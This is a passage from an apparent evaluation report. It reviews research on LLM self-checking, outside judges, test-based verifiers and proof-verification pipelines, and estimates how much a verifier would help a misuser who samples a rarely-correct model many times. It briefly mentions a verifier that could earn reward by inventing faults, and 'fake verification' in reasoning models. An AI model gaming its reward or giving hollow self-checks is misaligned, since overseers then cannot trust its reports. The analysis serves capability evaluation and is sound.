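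The same experiment is also relevant to a user who learns from real failures. Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a perfect checker and varied how much it disclosed. On three tasks, GPT-4 did about as well when the checker said only that an answer was wrong as when it named the first error, and fresh attempts with no feedback did about as well too. They conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters. Blocksworld, a planning task, is a large exception, since knowing where an attempt failed helped considerably more than fresh attempts. Success was 60% when the checker said only "wrong", 68% with 15 fresh attempts and 87% when the checker named the first error.

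### Where self-checking worked

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the conflicting research published up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its answers on general tasks. They also examined the best-known positive results. RCI, a method for computer tasks, used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Reflexion, on HotpotQA, gave the model feedback on whether its answer was correct. Self-Refine gave the model worse instructions for its first attempt than for its revision, and in some cases gave it mislabelled examples.

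Models could usually fix an error once something reliable had pointed it out, so their main difficulty was finding errors. Kamoi and colleagues therefore expect self-correction to work when a model has an outside source of feedback, such as a program that runs its code, or when researchers have trained it on a large amount of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. They found that self-correction through prompting alone was effective only on tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each person's birthplace separately.

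A user can also ask about each step of a long technical answer in turn, but unlike names on a list, the steps depend on each other, so ten individually plausible steps may still fail together. Checking a single step often means answering a question of fact, and in the experiments below, a model's assessment of its own answers added very little on such questions.

Kamoi and colleagues also criticise the negative results because most of those studies used simple review prompts, and anyone trying to show that self-checking fails should try good ones. Huang and colleagues' prompts were a sentence or two long. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) prompts the model to go through a mathematical proof sentence by sentence, quote each sentence before discussing it, and compare steps with those in other solutions. A model that misses errors when given a brief prompt could do much better with these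 instructions, so the early failures set a lower bound on what self-checking can do, just as a failed capability test does.

### Measuring the gap

The self-correction experiments combine two abilities, judging an answer and writing a better one. Song and colleagues isolated judging by measuring the generation-verification gap. For each question, they drew 128 answers from a model, had the same model judge each answer once, and compared accuracy before and after discarding the low-scoring ones. The model did not rewrite any answers, so bad advice on revision could not lower accuracy. They collected verdicts in several ways: from the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", from a pass/fail verdict or a mark out of ten given after written reasoning, and from knockout tournaments between answers.

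The models were open, released in 2023 and 2024, and had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. On mathematics, the smallest had gaps of zero or less. Medium-sized and large models had positive gaps if they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, but one-word verdicts were unreliable for several medium-sized models. With some checking methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement also grew steadily with training compute. This is the main reason not to assume that later models share the failures of 2023.

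The sharpest contrast came from Sudoku, which Song and colleagues tested with 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of them and gained nothing from checking itself. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and 25.8% of the answers it kept after checking were right, so checking multiplied the odds of being right by about 3.6. If the same multiplier applied to a model that is right 2% of the time, about 7% of its kept answers would be right. A user would still need about fourteen trials per success, down from fifty.

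Asking the model to check its answers in several different ways helped a little more. In one comparison, Qwen-2 72B gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from any single kind of check and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three kinds. The verdicts from different kinds of check were only weakly correlated, so the checks did not simply duplicate one another.

Two other findings suggest that a persistent user would run into limits. When Song and colleagues asked models to mark answers out of ten, the most common mark from every model was ten. A user who accepted only tens would therefore still accept many of the answers, and could not set a stricter threshold. When they repeatedly trained models on the answers the models had approved, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and pass@k fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have been unable to recognise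 rare correct answers. If so, this weakness would hinder a misuser whose model has a 2% success rate, since that model's correct answers are rare.

### Training a model to judge itself

Most of these models had never been trained to judge their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such training on three small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. They trained two versions of each model on mathematics, rewarding one for each correct answer and the other for each correct verdict on its own answers. Then they had each version judge solutions written by another model.

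| Model | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to check solutions also teaches it to solve problems, but that training it to solve problems does not teach it to check. The first claim holds up fairly well. Averaged over six benchmarks, the models trained only to judge were about as accurate at answering as those trained to answer, and the largest of them reached that accuracy with about a quarter of the text. The second claim is true of the two smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters, training to answer improved judgment by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from training to judge. Frontier models are far larger, so their checking may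 not have lagged behind their problem-solving.

A verifier with 69.5% accuracy is also weak. If its errors fall equally on right and wrong answers, it is 2.3 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. A user whose answers were right 2% of the time would then find that 4.4% of the accepted ones were right. The gains in practice were small too. Chen and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model produce many answers to each question, then chose among them by combining a majority vote with the model's own verdicts. After the model was trained to judge answers, adding its verdicts improved accuracy by 1.2 points on one benchmark, 1.4 on another and nothing on a third. On a fourth, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Before the training, the verdicts had made almost no difference on three benchmarks and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the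 other.

This training also needs an answer key, so that software can score each verdict as right or wrong. Chen and colleagues left out every question on which all of the model's answers were wrong, because the model learned little from such questions. The results are therefore least informative about tasks the model rarely solves, which are the tasks that inability claims concern.

Recent reasoning models often appear to check their work partway through an answer without being specially trained to. Chen and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that most of this checking is "fake verification", which has little effect on the final answer. They also state that even the most powerful models often cannot verify their own outputs reliably, but they base this on earlier papers and did not test such models themselves.

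### Facts the model does not have

A model can check a sum by redoing the working, which may reveal a mistake, but a fact has no working to redo. Song and colleagues predicted that self-checking would add little on factual questions, because a model that never learned the fact has nothing to check against, and one that did would usually have answered correctly already. In their test on 3,610 trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and discarding the answers it rated doubtful improved that by less than a third of a percentage point. No model in the family gained as much as one point.

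In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models from 2024 and 2025 on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. Every model learned to recognise a fact before it could produce it. For a while, a model could reliably confirm the name of the cure but almost never produce it when asked. When training moved on to unrelated material, the models' ability to produce the facts fell sharply, while their ability to recognise them fell much less.

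The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, flagship models when the paper came out in May 2026. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of correct ones and 12% of altered ones. The ratio of its true-accept rate to its false-accept rate was therefore 6.7, about as good as GPT-4's on the Game of 24. A verifier with that ratio raises the ceiling on a user's chance of being right to 87% if the user starts at 50%, and to 12% if the user starts at 2%.

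The two experiments tested different things, so they don't show that newer models have overcome Song and colleagues' objection. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, whereas in self-verification the wrong answers come from the model, so they are ones it already finds likely. Davidson and colleagues define the two situations separately but did not test the second by having the models choose among many of their own attempts. When they asked whether a song had held a certain position in the American music charts in a given week, the models were noticeably worse at rejecting a song that had held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random hit. A model's own mistakes are probably more like the song from the neighbouring week, so it may be worse at rejecting them too. Some of the difference between the papers' results may also come from the models' ages or from Song and colleagues'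 use of a one-word verdict.

Whether a model can recognise a fact depends on how much data about it was in the model's training set. Davidson and colleagues describe three stages. With very little data, a model can neither produce the fact nor recognise it. With more, it can recognise the fact but not reliably produce it, and with plenty it can do both. Share prices reached the last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it for any year. A misuser can gain from self-checking only in the middle stage, and even then the model has to produce the right answer at least once to recognise it.

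Higher reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to the frontier models' ability to recall facts or to their overall accuracy in judging them. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, and Gemini 3 less likely to accept statements. In mathematics, by contrast, written reasoning made the verdicts of Song and colleagues' models more dependable. Smaller, cheaper versions of the frontier models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, which matters for a verifier. GPT 5.4 Nano mostly declined to answer questions on the less well-covered topics but was less cautious when asked to confirm an answer.

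When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to a question, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct. The new training material didn't include a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real updates seldom include one. A model may therefore accept both the old and new answers in a field where better information has replaced worse, and its false-accept rate there may be far above its average.

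### Does a model favour its own text?

One simple explanation for bad self-checking is self-preference, in which a model approves an answer because it sounds like something the model would write. Song and colleagues treat the cluster of ten-out-of-ten marks as an example of this bias and note that earlier work had also observed it. The marks alone don't prove self-preference, because a model that gives every answer full marks would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the model's marks for its own answers with its marks for equally good answers from elsewhere.

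Some evidence points the other way. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models preferred the output of stronger models to their own. The models in Huang and colleagues' experiments also changed their answers too easily. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed its answer about a quarter of the time, and it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues suspect that asking a model to review an answer hints that something is wrong with it.

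Both habits make a model a worse verifier. Too much suspicion mainly means that a misuser has to draw more attempts, while too much approval lowers the precision ceiling. A false belief that the model holds also lowers the ceiling, even if the model doesn't favor its own answers.

### What the sceptics' results still cover

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual checking from computational checking, in which a procedure can settle whether an answer is right. This distinction is a good guide to which early results are now outdated.

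The sceptical papers are now weak evidence about how well models check computation. They tested models from 2023, mostly with brief prompts, and even then GPT-4 was a useful judge of Game of 24 answers and ordinary Blocksworld plans. Song and colleagues found larger gains in larger models, and Chen and colleagues found that training improves judgment further. An evaluator in 2026 should not cite Huang and colleagues to argue that a current model can't find errors in its own calculations. Their warning about hidden answer keys still applies to any model, so anyone who reports a gain from self-checking should show that no part of the set-up had access to the correct answers.

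The case for scepticism about self-checking is stronger for factual questions. Frontier models can recognise some facts that they cannot reliably recall, but additional reasoning has not improved this recognition much. They can neither recall nor recognise facts that their training barely covered.

Many of the tasks behind inability claims are practical procedures that involve both quantities a model can recalculate and claims about how materials or equipment behave, which it can only remember. If self-checking removes the arithmetic errors but leaves the factual ones, the surviving answers will look cleaner and more consistent, and a novice may well trust them more than their success rate deserves. Suppose half of all attempts contain an arithmetic error, 4% have the facts right, and the two are independent, which gives the usual success rate of 2%. Checking the arithmetic perfectly without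 checking the facts would raise that rate to 4%.

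## Experiments with a second model or a panel of judges

A second model may not share the false beliefs that weaken self-checking, and a misuser can often access several models about as easily as one. Early experiments with outside checkers gave poor results, but the checkers were weak.

### Votes and reward models

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems and tried three ways of choosing one: the most common answer, the answer that scored highest with a reward model (a separate model trained to score outputs), and the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. A user with a perfect checker would therefore have gained more than 15 percentage points from the extra 9,900 attempts, but a user with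 these methods would have gained less than one.

A majority vote cannot find rare correct answers, but a good enough reward model could have found them. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the same model's solutions to GSM8K problems, all with the right final answer, to see whether the model had reasoned correctly or guessed. More than 90% of the reasoning was sound. On problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and the other three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. So correct answers usually came with sound reasoning that a better verifier could have recognised. The plateau is evidence about one small reward model from 2024, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that current models would do as badly on the same answers.

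### Tests that accept wrong programs

Software tests written by people don't depend on a language model's beliefs, so they make a useful comparison. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks that come with a few tests per task. They treated these tests as the verifier and much more thorough tests, which other researchers later wrote for the same tasks, as the truth. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

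Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. Since that share is the precision ceiling, no number of attempts would have brought those models level with GPT-4o. A misuser limited to a weak open model could make up for its weakness with more attempts if they had a perfect checker, but with these tests they often could not. The tests were also better than most misusers could expect to have, because they came with the task and, in this set-up, never rejected a correct program.

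The problem was concentrated in tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on those tasks than on the full set. Some of the wrong programs had ordinary logical errors that the tests missed. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

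Stroebl and colleagues then measured what happens when acting on a wrong program carries a penalty. For each task they shuffled the 200 programs 1,000 times and took the first one that passed within K attempts. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. With a loss of 4 points, the best K was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. As in their theoretical model, this is because the tasks still unsolved after a few attempts are mostly hard ones.

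However, the best number of attempts is not always small. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which did best with far more attempts when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, so an evaluator has no good way to predict which pattern a new model will follow.

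### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval programs and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this false-accept rate rose almost perfectly in step with the model's accuracy. The result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models had more errors among their passing programs, because they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. Then 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's, because the strong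 model makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

The advantage disappears on a task where the strong model is rarely right. If a model is right 2% of the time and its verifier accepts every correct answer and 1.5% of wrong ones, the precision ceiling is 58%. If the verifier instead accepts 31% of wrong answers, the ceiling is 6%. An evaluator who measures a verifier on an old model's mistakes and applies the result to a new model could badly overestimate how much the verifier helps a misuser. Part of the rise from 1.5% to 31% probably comes from the tasks, since a strong model makes most of its mistakes on tasks with unclear instructions or thin tests. But the false-accept rate still depends on both the verifier and the generator, so evaluators have to measure it again when the generator changes.

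Adjusting the pass mark is a partial remedy for verifiers that give scores. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from a large and a small Llama-3.1 model. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the large model's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give. The reward models had been giving the large model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong, and a stricter pass mark for that model cancelled this out. A novice misuser could not set that pass mark without a set of answers known to be correct.

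### Eight judges on mathematics and science

The most direct measurements of LLM judges use a public collection of answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with verdicts from eight LLM judges on each answer. Iyengar treated each call as asking one of the eight judges, picked at random, and compared the verdict from a single call with the majority verdict from nine calls. The mathematics problems come from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The last two rows apply the results to the model that is right 2% of the time.

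| MATH-500 | One call | Majority of nine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| Precision ceiling at a 2% success rate | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Effective sampling budget at a 2% success rate | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A single judge would help the user of the 2% model less than one extra perfectly checked attempt, and the other eight calls would add nothing. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, so a majority vote mostly confirmed the errors. Nine calls lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems. The measured effect on success ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.1 points.

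On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences, taking the majority verdict of nine calls did help. The majority accepted wrong answers 25% less often than a single call and correct answers 7% more often, which improves the odds that an accepted answer is right by about 43%. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points when the user chose among 4 answers, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. The benefit grows with the number of answers because a lenient verifier has more wrong answers to accept in a larger batch.

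The results on the two benchmarks differ because the judges' verdicts were correlated to different degrees. In Iyengar's fitted model, verdicts on wrong GPQA answers were close to independent, so a vote averaged out many of the errors. Verdicts on wrong MATH-500 answers were much more strongly correlated. This is a little surprising, since shared mistakes might seem more likely on questions of scientific knowledge than on mathematics. A general impression of a subject is therefore a poor guide to whether a panel will help.

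An evaluator who knew the judges' average error rates would also have overestimated the benefit. With the pooled GPQA rates, the success formula predicts a gain of 10.0 points with 64 answers, about twice the real gain. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and averaging hid this. When Iyengar used each question's own rates, the formula predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

The generator is old and the judges are well behind current models, so 50.7% is not a reliable estimate of a judge's false-accept rate in 2026. The closest recent figures, for GPT 5.4 on basketball scores, come from a different task in which researchers made up the wrong answers. A current judge's false-accept rate on wrong answers written by another current model could be much higher or much lower than either result.

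### Why one attempt makes a judge look useless

The number of attempts affects the result when a model judges the work of software agents, which make repairs in many steps. Iyengar used repeated attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent to repair 492 real software faults. An LLM judge estimated the probability that each repair was correct. With one attempt, the agent succeeded 32.5% of the time. Discarding repairs that the judge rated below 50% lowered the success rate to 25.1%.

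The fall is almost certain with a single attempt, because a filter can only discard it. The two figures imply that the judge accepted about 77% of correct repairs (25.1 divided by 32.5), but they don't show how many wrong ones it accepted. With more attempts, the best way to use the judge's scores changed, which a test on single attempts would not have shown. Among the fixed pass marks, a lenient one worked best with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more. Taking the repair with the highest score beat every fixed pass mark from two attempts onwards, and by 16 attempts it was 4.4 points ahead of the best of them.

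The experiment also shows that pooling results from different problems can make a judge look better than it is. Across all the repairs, the judge scored a correct one above a wrong one 79% of the time, but among repairs of the same fault it did so 75% of the time. It gave higher scores to repairs of easier faults, so part of its apparent skill was in recognising easy problems. That doesn't help a misuser choose among attempts at a single task, so evaluators should use the figure for attempts at the same task.

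### Does a judge from another family do better?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of self-checking with outside checking. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, on nine benchmarks. Each judge reasoned in writing and then called an answer correct or incorrect. The main measure, "verifier gain", is the precision ceiling minus the generator's accuracy. Across 144 pairs of models, it predicted the actual improvement from sampling until the judge accepted an answer, and it did so better with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

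Verification helped most when judges checked answers from other model families, less when they checked other models in their own family, and least when they checked their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Larger models were more accurate judges overall, mainly because they rejected fewer correct answers. Their false-accept rates often rose. For a misuser whose model is rarely right, the false-accept rate matters far more than the rate of rejecting correct answers, so a larger judge with better overall accuracy could still be a worse choice.

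Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using numerical representations of the text. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within and across families. Between families, the gain from checking fell as similarity rose. This result is more useful than the comparison of family labels, because the labels separate some closely related models. The "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's outputs, and the study counts a base model as a different family from its own finished version.

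The results support using a different model as the judge, but they probably exaggerate the benefit. Lu and colleagues averaged each judge's results over the generators in each group. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker generators, which have more room for improvement than the strong model itself. For example, a judge that accepts correct answers five times as readily as wrong ones would raise one generator's accuracy from 90% to 98%, but a weaker generator's from 30% to 68%. False-accept rates avoid this problem, but a weak model's wrong answers may also be easier to reject, as they were with the HumanEval tests. Averages over many generators therefore don't show which judge works best on the answers of one particular model, which is what a misuser would want to know, usually about the strongest model they can get.

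Training models to reason made the contrast sharper. In both Qwen lines, post-training raised the false-accept rate in self-checking and lowered the gain from it, but raised the gain from checking other families' answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while answering, so another check adds little. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases are weak evidence of checking, since they may be only "fake verification". A simpler explanation would be that whatever led the model to an answer also leads it to accept that answer when checking.

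Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school or competition mathematics than on GPQA, general-knowledge questions and commonsense questions. On the knowledge questions, an outside judge is useful mainly when it has knowledge that the generator lacks. Outside judges also helped more on tasks that the models could already solve fairly often. If a generator succeeds at a misuser's task only 2% of the time, a judge with no more relevant knowledge than the generator would probably find that task hard to check as well.

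### Finer scores on recent agents

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested judging on much stronger generators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their starting point was that ordinary judges throw away information. A judge that marks answers from 1 to 5 may give two attempts the same mark while leaning towards one of them. The lean is visible in the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible mark, so Kwok and colleagues used the average mark, weighted by those probabilities:

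score = average over criteria and repeats of Σ (probability of a mark × value of that mark)

They varied the number of possible scores, repeated judgments, and separate criteria. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2025. They measured how often it gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long computer tasks that an agent does by typing commands.

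| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From the coarsest scale to 20 possible marks | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 judgment to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

Each change raised accuracy by a few points, on a scale where a coin toss would score 50%. One judgment with the weighted score was about as accurate as an ordinary judge's average over 16 judgments. Much of the advantage came from breaking ties, since the ordinary judge gave both attempts the same mark in 27% of comparisons. On one pair of attempts at speeding up a database query, the ordinary judge tied 88 times in 100 and gave the right attempt the higher mark the other 12 times. The weighted score with 20 marks never tied. It was higher for the right attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. If the user had broken the ordinary judge's ties at random, they would have picked the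 right attempt about 56 times.

A weighted score could also rank the many answers that self-checking models marked ten out of ten. The ranking may not be accurate at the very top of the scale, which matters most to a user who draws hundreds of attempts. An accuracy of 78.3% in comparing pairs corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of roughly 0.78. A user who picked the higher-scoring of two answers would raise the 2% model's success rate to 3.1%.

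In the full tests, Kwok and colleagues had the judge choose among several attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Judge's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1 from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real software faults. The judge recovered 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench. Because coverage grows more slowly with each extra attempt, the judge's choice among five attempts on Terminal-Bench was at most as good as a perfect choice among 2.5, and its choice among three on SWE-Bench was at most as good as a perfect choice among 1.5. Some of the SWE-Bench gain also came from having a strong model in the pool, since Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three models, reached 76.8% without a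 judge. On MedAgentBench, which simulates work with patient records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%.

These small gains don't show the limit of what current judges can do. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and weaker than the models it was judging, and it still improved on them, so a stronger judge might recover much more. The result is also relevant to misuse because it suggests that a person who has one strong model doesn't necessarily need a second equally strong one.

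The tests are less informative about a model that is almost always wrong, because the generators succeeded on most tasks and the judge usually had several good attempts to choose from. Agents also leave a record of commands, error messages and test results, and under one of the three criteria the judge had to look for signs of failure in that record. In the database example, the judge could see that the agent in the failed attempt had never compared its query's result with the original query's on the real database. A written laboratory procedure that nobody has carried out has no such record. Kwok and colleagues also report comparisons between attempts but no true- or false-accept rates, so their results don't give a precision ceiling for a user who needs to know whether any attempt is good enough to act on.

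### Shared errors and the value of combining checkers

Kwok and colleagues found that the gains from repeating a judgment shrank as they added more, which they attribute to biases that recur on the harder examples. Splitting the question into criteria improved results further because each criterion drew attention to a different kind of failure. Adding a different model could help for the same reason if it makes different mistakes.

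Models often fail on the same problems, which limits the value of a second generator as well as a second judge. On Iyengar's 128 MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on each problem had a correlation of 0.80, though different companies trained them. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Dividing the attempts between the two models added 1.6 points to coverage, but it would have added 5 if their failures had been independent. Much larger collections of systems also share failures. Of the 500 faults in SWE-Bench Verified, 26 were repaired by none of the 175 agent systems whose results Iyengar collected. No judge could have helped with those, because there was no correct repair to choose.

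Combining checkers can help even when they share failures. Iyengar also tested the scores from Weaver, a 2025 method that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, the generator was right about 78% of the time. Choosing an answer that the LLM judges accepted raised this to about 81%. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score raised it to 86% with 4 answers to choose from and 93% with 64. This is a large gain on a benchmark where a third of wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, probably because a combined score can rank answers that would all pass a yes-or-no vote.

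On GPQA's science questions, the best method for mathematics did worse than the simplest one. The answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, while a single call to a judge gave between 46% and 49%. A user could not have known this from the scores alone. Iyengar's solution is to test the methods on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong. An expert could build such a set for their own field. A novice could borrow one from a public benchmark, but because the ranking reversed between MATH-500 and GPQA, there is good reason to doubt that the method that did best on the benchmark would also be best for a practical task in another subject.

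## Expert-graded tests in fields without a ready check

In nearly all the experiments so far, software or an answer key determined which answers were right. Many claims that a model cannot do something concern work that nobody can check that way, such as a plan for a laboratory procedure. The nearest harmless comparisons are tests in which experts had to read and judge the answers. Most of these tests cover mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, and a few cover scientific research.

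### Contest proofs

A proof has no final number to check against an answer key, and one bad step can invalidate an otherwise convincing argument. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 answers to 80 recent contest problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models of 2025. Annotators, most with advanced training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps with the official solutions at hand, and reviewers checked their marks in three rounds. A step counted as wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was correct.

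Pandit and colleagues then had 29 AI verifiers mark the answers. For each verifier they report the ordinary average A and the harmonic average H of two rates, the true-accept rate t and the share of wrong answers rejected, 1 − f. Those averages are enough to recover the pair:

t and 1 − f = A ± √(A(A − H))

The formula doesn't show which rate is which. But a split of 42 correct and 158 wrong answers reproduces the scores of all the verifiers below, and with that split, only one assignment of the rates gives whole numbers of answers. The last column applies the recovered rates to a model that is right 2% of the time.

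| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision ceiling at a 2% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 9% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 80% | 2.4% |

The weaker verifiers accepted nearly everything, so they were almost useless. With GPT-5 as the judge, a user who could test answers in the real world would need about five trials per success instead of 50.

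GPT-5's 6% would probably be higher on a strong model's mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 68 of the 158 wrong answers, and its errors were the easiest to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, both for GPT-5 and for Gemini itself. Longer reasoning helped the verifiers considerably. Pandit and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, but this did little better than one quick verdict and much worse than a single slow one.

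Cheaper judges have also become fairly good at grading proofs. *Hard2Verify* used models from 2025, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared inexpensive judges with expert grades on 435 AI-written proofs, of which the experts passed 94. A judge that rejected every proof would have agreed with the experts 78% of the time, so the paper uses kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.61 and 0.73. On graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) found mostly moderate agreement between an LLM judge and each of three human experts, and suggests that the judge had trouble with subtle errors of definition in long proofs.

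### Checking and repairing in a loop

The self-critique loops of 2023 mostly made answers worse. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a very different result on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. (Yichen Huang was not part of the earlier work on self-correction.) In their pipeline, a model writes a proof and improves it once. The same model, with a different prompt, then lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. Another step can remove mistaken objections before the model revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only when it passes five checks.

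With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. In an independent test, the same models wrote 32 answers to each problem, chose the best themselves, and scored between 21% and 38%. The group that ran this test later tried the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from checking, because the pipeline also raises the success rate p by giving the model far more time to think and letting it repair a promising proof. Huang and Yang have no measured error rates for their verifier, but their impression is that it seldom misses a critical error and sometimes objects to gaps that a mathematician would ignore. The source of the gain hardly matters to a misuser, since the whole pipeline runs on prompts and a publicly available model.

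DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only to reach correct final answers often approved invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. They had mathematicians score a sample of AI-written proofs, then rewarded a verifier for matching the scores. Because the verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof a low score for invented reasons, they also trained a second checker to confirm that the reported faults existed.

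For each of the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best until one passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The model fully solved 20 of 24 problems across three contests, and all the solved ones passed every check. On the unsolved problems, it could typically identify real faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging for AI verification, but four unsolved problems are too few to establish how often a wrong proof would survive 64 checks.

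### Seven hundred open problems

Contest problems have known solutions, which the annotators could consult. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied an AI verifier to questions whose answers they did not know. For a week in December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent with a built-in verifier, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open.

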